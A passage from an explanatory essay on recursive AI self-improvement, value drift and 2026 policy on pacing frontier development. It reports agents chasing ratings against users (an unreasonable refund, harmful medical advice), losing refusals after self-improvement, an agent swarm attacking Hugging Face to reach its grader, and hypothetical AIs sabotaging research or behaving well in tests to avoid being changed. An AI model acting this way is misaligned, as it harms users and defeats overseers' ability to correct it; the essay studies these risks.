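These results are the closest to value drift, because the change was in the weights and was unintended. They could still reflect lost skill, since a model that stops refusing may care less about avoiding harm or may have become worse at recognising harmful requests. Measuring refusals does not distinguish the two. The phishing result looks more like forgetting, because a fraudulent website rarely helps an agent, whatever its goal.

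In the memory experiments, the model's weights stayed the same. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down the strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, it was far more likely to comply with requests for harmful code. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser started with an agent that answered in one step and searched for an arrangement of steps that scored better on programming problems. The arrangement it selected produced three answers and combined them. The final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one, even though the arrangement looked harmless.

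| Measure | Before | After self-improvement | After adding a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

An added instruction to treat the notes as references and decide independently recovered about a quarter of the memory agent's lost refusals. Extra safety training raised the self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the original level.

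The workflow agent used the same language model before and after optimisation, but the system as a whole became more dangerous because the optimiser had found a way of combining the model's answers that made bad ones more likely to get through. Someone inspecting the model for a change in values would have found none, so it would be odd to say that the agent had acquired a new goal.

### The refund that changed an agent's behaviour

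Another of Shao's memory experiments shows how much can depend on one event. A simulated customer-service agent handled requests for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

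Yudkowsky and Soares expect early accidents to determine which of a self-modifying AI's preferences prevail, and this is a small recorded case of an accident with lasting effects. But it came from a single simulation, and the agent stored the lesson in its memory as plain text, where anyone could find and delete it. An agent that trained itself on its own refund decisions might store the same lesson in its weights.

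Shao and colleagues then wrote 40 cases with misleading histories of success in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models. In one case, a medical agent whose soothing replies had earned good feedback told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In more than 60 per cent of cases, most of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, no model did so in any case.

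Removing the memories removed the behaviour, so the models' underlying dispositions had probably not changed. The agents had adopted a subgoal, earning high ratings, that normally goes along with helping people, and they kept pursuing it even when it did not help them. Pei Wang's account of subgoals that become independent of the goals they came from predicts something like this. But the cases were designed to mislead, so the 60 per cent figure does not measure how often ordinary experience would mislead an agent.

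The experiments with tools tested how competently agents handle security. In 25 test cases, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5 per cent of the results were unsafe, because the tool had a flaw or the agent skipped a check. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful model refused 7.28 per cent of the time, but this rose to 69 per cent when it was told to assess safety first, so it evidently had much of the required skill and had not applied it. Nothing in these results suggests that the agents wanted insecure software.

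### Drift during a long task

An agent can also stray from its goal without modifying itself. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions, then exposed them to competing goals or had them spend time on another goal as a means to the first. They measured how far each agent's behaviour departed from a neutral baseline over transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and something in the environment pushed against the original goal.

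Further tests suggested that pattern-matching was part of the cause. As the transcript grew, the agents became more inclined to continue whatever pattern it contained. An agent that has spent a long time earning money to pay for a project may keep earning money because most of the transcript shows it doing so. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on the same software and states a similar conclusion about newer agents in its subtitle, "Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals".

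This drift affects a goal that the agent reads from its prompt, and starting a new conversation removes the accumulated text. It therefore shows how loosely a model can follow an instruction, but leaves open whether training gave the model deeper aims that also shift. The drift would still matter in a self-improving system, because the rewrites an agent accepts remain after the session ends. If the agent follows its instructions less and less closely over a long session of choosing among rewrites, those it accepts late in the session may serve something else.

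Arike and colleagues point out that drift is also reassuring in one way, because a model secretly pursuing a harmful goal would be more dangerous if it could stick to that goal for a long time. Better goal stability would remove a source of accidents but also make deliberate deception easier to sustain.

### Drift over repeated improvements

To test the first position directly, researchers would have to follow one system through many rounds of self-improvement and compare its later values with its original ones. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for preserving alignment during self-improvement, sets up a measurement of this kind. In each cycle, the researchers evaluate the model's answers for quality and drift, then use the results to write a prompt meant to improve the model. They measure drift from the original model rather than from the previous version, so they can catch the slow drift that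 Goertzel's metagoal would miss.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports that the evidence so far shows alignment-related outcomes can shift over a limited series of updates, but that nobody yet knows what happens over longer ones. Absolute Zero's steady decline over 200 steps fits the first half of Yudkowsky's account, in which haphazard improvement damages values that nobody is checking. None of these studies provides evidence about the second half, the freeze, which requires a system that can foresee how a rewrite would change its goals and refuse it. The systems studied cannot choose whether to be rewritten.

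### How much of AI research AI now does

The largest experiment in self-improvement is happening inside AI companies, where models help build their successors. Most of the figures on this work come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, described public knowledge as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and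 in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In both cases people chose the task and defined success. They also did so when Claude agents worked on the open research problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. On the measure Anthropic's researchers had set, the agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost through weak supervision, compared with 23 per cent for two people who had worked for about a week. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic says large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals.

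Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index the company published in September of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

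About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. In August, an automatic monitor examined about a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. The count covers only actions the monitor classified as unacceptable, so it does not show what the agents were trying to do. It would leave out an agent that pursued a harmful goal through actions the monitor allowed.

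### How fast the work is going

The most recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that the details would help others develop AI faster.

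According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still direct the research, and much of the benefit comes from using models as assistants.

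In September, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 gave a lower estimate of the speed-up, 1.5 or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He attributes part of the later rise to METR's inclusion of models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks progress has already passed the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic says only that it may soon do so. A range of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either view.

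The estimate may also be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* METR's caution that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better by comparison.

Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if they are right, the whole research programme need not go 12 times as fast. Suppose half of the work speeds up by a factor of 12 and the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, does not speed up at all. The overall speed-up is

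$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

METR's figure uses a different starting point, so the two figures need not match. The example still shows how large gains for individuals can produce a modest overall gain.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary feedback loop, which most technologies have, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to make AI progress accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of training compute stop growing. This can happen while people still do some of the work. Full automation does not guarantee it, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

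Suppose AI does all the research, every doubling of its ability also doubles its research speed, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling requires three times as much work as the previous one, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though no people are involved. If each requires only one and a half times as much work, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. METR's measurements don't show which case is closer to the truth. Training compute was still growing while Anthropic's progress accelerated, and one year is a short time to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

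These figures measure ability and speed, not whether Claude's goals have changed from one generation to the next. People still decide what the training should aim for, but models help judge the work. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code before it can go in, and expects human review to become a bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the amount Claude writes. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot service. Those bugs had caused visible problems, but a mistake in training code that slightly altered a successor's values might have no visible effect for a long time.

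## Whether goal-stable systems should be built first

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, although nobody can guarantee that a model's values will carry over to its successor. Some writers on AI safety have long argued that researchers should first find out how to keep a system's goals stable while it modifies itself, and only then build a system that can rewrite itself extensively.

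### The premises

The case for this order has four premises:

1. A system may start to improve itself before anyone can foresee what it will come to pursue.
2. The values it ends up with may become permanent.
3. Those values are unlikely to be good for people by chance.
4. Researchers can work out how to keep goals stable before anyone builds such a system.

If all four are true, developers have a strong reason to solve goal stability first.

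The argument has no standard source. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had to piece a version together himself. He defined the "Scary Idea" of the institute, a research group Yudkowsky had co-founded, as the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, agreed that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for this claim that satisfied him. The four premises are easier to defend than the Scary Idea because they don't imply that disaster is nearly certain.

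| Writer | Premise in dispute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | None | His default case is drift followed by a freeze |
| Omohundro | Nobody can foresee the result (in part) | Self-improvement produces a predictable kind of system, though its goal could be almost anything |
| Loosemore | The values are unlikely to be good by chance | A capable machine would notice its design errors and repair them |
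| Wang | The values may become permanent | A learning system's goals keep changing |
| Goertzel | All but the first | Goals can keep evolving, human values are robust, and theory needs experiments |
| Yampolskiy | Researchers can solve the problem beforehand | Nobody can make a superhuman system completely safe |

Yampolskiy's doubts about goal stability don't make it safer to build a self-improving AI. Someone who accepts the first three premises but thinks goal stability is unachievable has a reason never to build such a system.

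### Whether good values would survive by luck

Goertzel recalled Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute defending the Scary Idea in a 2010 class at Rutgers University. She argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have effectively no chance of being friendly to people. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to start with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise the system carefully and make it part of society.

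This is a good answer about a system's starting point, but the third premise is about where the system ends up. Whether the premise holds depends on how much the system drifts and how much drift people could tolerate. Suppose a system starts with ten features that matter to people, such as honesty and concern for suffering, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being lost along the way. If a good future requires all ten, its chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If keeping at least eight is enough, the chance is about 93 per cent.

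The Singularity Institute's writers thought human values were so fragile that an AI with almost the right values could still produce a terrible future. Goertzel thought they were fairly robust, because they have taken many forms and changed throughout history. However, during those changes each generation grew up among the people it would replace, and an AI's values could change without any such connection to human life.

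Muehlhauser asked Goertzel about a machine whose utility function would be maximised by turning every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel suspected that no highly intelligent system could stay devoted to such a stupid goal. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected real systems to run partly on implicit processes and to drift away from some goals and towards others. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. Even if he is right that a system will abandon one absurd goal, we would still know little about which goal it will adopt instead.

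### Experiments before theory

Goertzel objected mainly to the idea of solving the problem beforehand. He doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. A proof about an ideal computer applies to a physical one only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists sometimes revise those. Nobody can state "friendliness" precisely enough to prove that a system has it. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would be unpredictable to some degree. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to build.

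He proposed starting with simple systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids. Researchers would study these systems' ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or do something else.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) proposes nine ways to make friendly AGI more likely, without trying to guarantee it. They include giving the AGI a stable, hierarchical goal system and keeping the early stages of recursive self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. Goertzel therefore wanted goal stability too, but he did not want work on AGI to wait for it.

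Goertzel and Pitt advised developing AGI "sooner not later", before the world had enough technical infrastructure for people with little interest in ethics to rush ahead by brute force. Companies now train models with enormous amounts of computing power, so the opportunity to follow that advice has largely passed.

Supporters of building goal-stable systems first can reply that an early experiment might improve itself out of control before anyone had learned from it. Goertzel thought this very unlikely until a system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person. Experience so far supports him, since researchers have run many small self-improving systems without a runaway. They also learned things that were not in the theorems, such as how easily an agent's changes can disable the check meant to measure its progress.

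Theoretical progress has also been slow, and nobody has yet shown that goal stability can be solved in advance. More than a decade after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, the best results still rest on assumptions that exclude most recursive self-improvement.

The systems studied in experiments so far, though, could neither foresee how a rewrite would change their goals nor refuse the rewrite. A system that could do both might behave well in tests to avoid being changed, which would make its behaviour poor evidence about its goals. Researchers can learn a great deal from weak systems, but they will need some theory to judge which lessons still apply to stronger ones.

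In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues much as Goertzel does. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He writes that studying the alignment of the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He considers today's models a rich source of evidence about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Under Goertzel's plan, people would stop at this point to decide what to build next.

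### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether anyone needs a self-modifying agent. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, such as translating languages or developing new services. AI could therefore speed up AI research recursively without any single agent having to rewrite itself. The improvement would be spread across many systems, and people would guide it. Drexler argues that strongly self-modifying agents will become less useful even as they become easier to build, because the services will already do what people might have wanted from them.

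For example, one service might suggest training methods, a second might test them, and a third might train the next version of the first. People would choose what to work on and what counts as an improvement. No service would evaluate changes to its own goals, so none would need to prove anything about a successor that shares its standards.

The problem could still return through the tests. If each version of the testing service learns from the results of the last, the definition of "better" can shift a little at each step without any agent rewriting itself. A collection of services can also behave worse than its parts, as the optimised workflow in Shao and colleagues' experiment did. A company using services would still have to keep its standards stable, but it could keep them outside the systems it was improving, where people could inspect them.

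Drexler accepts that AI services would reduce the problem of controlling AGI agents but not solve it. The services could also make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in the system as a whole. His argument that AGI agents offer little value applies to developers who want useful products, but it is less reassuring about people who would build one out of curiosity or a desire for power.

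Goertzel had earlier suggested an "AI Nanny", a system much more intelligent than humans that would watch over humanity and prevent disasters. He thought designers could build one without an architecture for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser doubted this because he accepted Omohundro's argument that an advanced AI will try to improve itself whatever its designers intended. The Nanny would be a single agent with a broad goal, so Omohundro's argument applies to it more directly than to a translation service.

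### An AI that would rather not improve

Salib thinks that a capable AI might itself insist on solving goal stability first. He imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips but that came to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the measure used in training, but it uses metal for a process the first AI doesn't care about. Copying the first AI's values directly into the successor would avoid this, but those values are spread across billions of parameters that the first AI can't interpret.

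Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and aligning a successor the hardest. An AI that gained the abilities from easiest to hardest would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

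One weakness of Salib's argument is that an AI might carelessly improve itself before it recognised the danger. Salib thinks this unlikely, because deliberate self-improvement requires an AI to understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code without needing any such understanding. Salib does not count systems like this as self-improving in his sense, though he regards tools that lack this understanding as a serious danger when people use them to improve AI. His argument therefore does not cover the haphazard systems that worry Yudkowsky most.

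An AI might also find upgrades that it considers safe, such as running on faster hardware or making exact copies of itself. Salib replies that copies might become rivals. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy will want to do the bending itself. He considers better hardware fairly low-risk, but thinks that even a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. People would also have a good chance of noticing if an AI started building a chip factory. Improving the scaffold is easier, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and would attract much less attention.

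People can also improve an AI that would prefer not to change. Salib recognises this and suggests that AIs might cooperate to sabotage the research by corrupting data or adding bugs. So far, models have helped build their successors when companies asked them to.

If Salib is right, research on goal stability could remove an obstacle to self-improvement by AIs with bad goals. Such an AI might be holding back only because it has no reliable way to pass its goals on, and a general method for preserving any goal would give it one. Salib describes a race in which people have a real chance to solve alignment before AIs do, and can then align the existing systems with human preferences. On this view, people must both discover the method first and use it to give those systems good goals before the systems use it to preserve bad ones.

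### Stabilising the wrong goal

The four premises do not cover whether designers would choose a good goal to stabilise. If they chose a bad one, the mistake could last a very long time.

Software that can copy itself exactly can avoid ageing and death, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in their paper on lock-in. Keeping several copies of a goal makes it very durable, so anyone who wanted to stop the system could not count on its goal becoming corrupted. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year. A system that keeps three copies, and each year restores any copy that differs from the other two, will lose the original only if at least two fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 in a million, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 100 million.

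A simple inequality shows when stability helps. Let g be the chance that the goal designers would stabilise is right, and let u be the chance that an unstable system would end well. If a stable system ends well only when its goal is right, stability improves the odds only if

$$g > u$$

An unstable system can end well because people correct it or because it drifts somewhere good. Let k be the chance that people are still able to correct it, a the chance that their corrections then lead to a good result, and d the chance of a good result without them. Then

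$$u = k\,a + (1-k)\,d$$

Suppose designers have a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right goal, corrections succeed 80 per cent of the time when people can make them, and drift alone ends well 5 per cent of the time.

| Chance that people can still correct the system | Chance of a good result if it is unstable | Effect of stabilising the goal, with a 30% chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | Improves the odds |
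| 33% | 30% | Makes no difference |
| 50% | 42.5% | Worsens the odds |
| 80% | 65% | Worsens the odds |

The case for building goal-stable systems first is therefore strongest when self-improvement is too fast for people to watch each step and undo mistakes. Goertzel expected gradual progress and Yudkowsky feared a sudden leap, so they could have agreed on the inequality and still disagreed about what to build first.

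Unreliable stability does not change which option is better. If the technique works with probability s, and otherwise leaves the system unstable, it changes the chance of a good result by

$$s\,g + (1-s)\,u - u = s\,(g-u)$$

A more reliable technique for keeping a system's goal stable makes a good choice of goal more valuable and a bad choice more harmful. Designers who are unsure of their goal should therefore try to improve their choice before they make the technique more reliable.

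Designers may also be able to avoid choosing between a fixed goal and an unstable system. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had a stable top-level goal of doing whatever is in fact Friendly, while its list of values stayed open to correction. With the numbers above and a 50 per cent chance that people can still make corrections, the first list would be right 30 per cent of the time. In the other 70 per cent of cases, corrections would lead to a good outcome with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total chance of a good outcome is 58 per cent, higher than with either a fixed goal or an unstable system. This holds only if the system remains willing to accept correction after every rewrite, which is itself a form of goal stability.

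### Waiting while others build

The inequality also leaves out other developers. While one careful group works on stability, a careless one may release an unstable system first. Let r be the chance of this and v the chance that the careless group's system ends well. Waiting is then the better choice only if

$$(1-r)\,g + r\,v > u$$

Suppose the careful group would have a 60 per cent chance of a good result after further research, but only a 40 per cent chance if it builds now. If the careless group builds first, the chance of a good result is 20 per cent. Waiting is then better only if the careless group has less than a 50 per cent chance of building first in the meantime. If both groups were equally likely to get a good result from an unstable system, waiting would be better whenever further research would raise the careful group's chance of a good result, however likely the careless group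 was to build first.

Goertzel thought nobody could stop the race to build AGI. He and Pitt expected that if some countries banned AGI research, others would continue it, and that governments could not draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary software. He also argued that delay could mean more deaths, since advanced AI might cure diseases that kill people every day. Those deaths matter, but their number depends on the length of the delay, whereas the harm from a permanent mistake could last as long as the system does. His argument is therefore stronger against waiting indefinitely for a proof than against waiting a year or two.

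Coordination changes the calculation by reducing r. An agreement that made every leading developer wait would remove much of the reason to hurry, even if it didn't improve anyone's theory of goals.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

By the summer, many employees of the leading companies wanted such an agreement. In July, 1,224 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly reads the statement as a request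 to prepare for future coordination. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories' difficulty is that no company can risk slowing down alone.

The US government had already delayed some models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that the model had similar capabilities. Goertzel and Pitt had thought the idea of a government holding back useful AI was absurd. But these restrictions covered who could use a finished model, and did not require its developer to show that the model's goals would survive further training.

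In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to reach the program that graded them. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

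Amodei wanted to use the extra time for alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Progress in any of these might help with goal stability. But he defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, and did not make training depend on solving a particular problem first.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of AI, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. He still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

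The speed limit is a waiting period between training a new model and using it to build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for any model that advances the frontier, with an exemption for safety research. It has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

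Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down slightly when the driver should stop. On what he calls an optimistic assumption, six more generations of Claude will pass after recursive self-improvement takes off and before AI reaches dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

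Others object to giving the government such power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video software company, who argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce the rules, and that large companies would shape those rules to keep out competitors. Google, a competitor, has not waited either, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

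None of these measures requires a developer to show that a system's goals will survive self-modification. The embedded evaluators come closest, because Amodei wants them to help assess the alignment of training pipelines as well as finished models, and one model's values could fail to reach the next during training. A waiting period could serve the same purpose if the rules specified what people must check before it ends. For example, they might have to compare the new model's values with those of both its immediate predecessor and the first model in the series, and keep the new model out of AI research if the difference exceeded a set limit.
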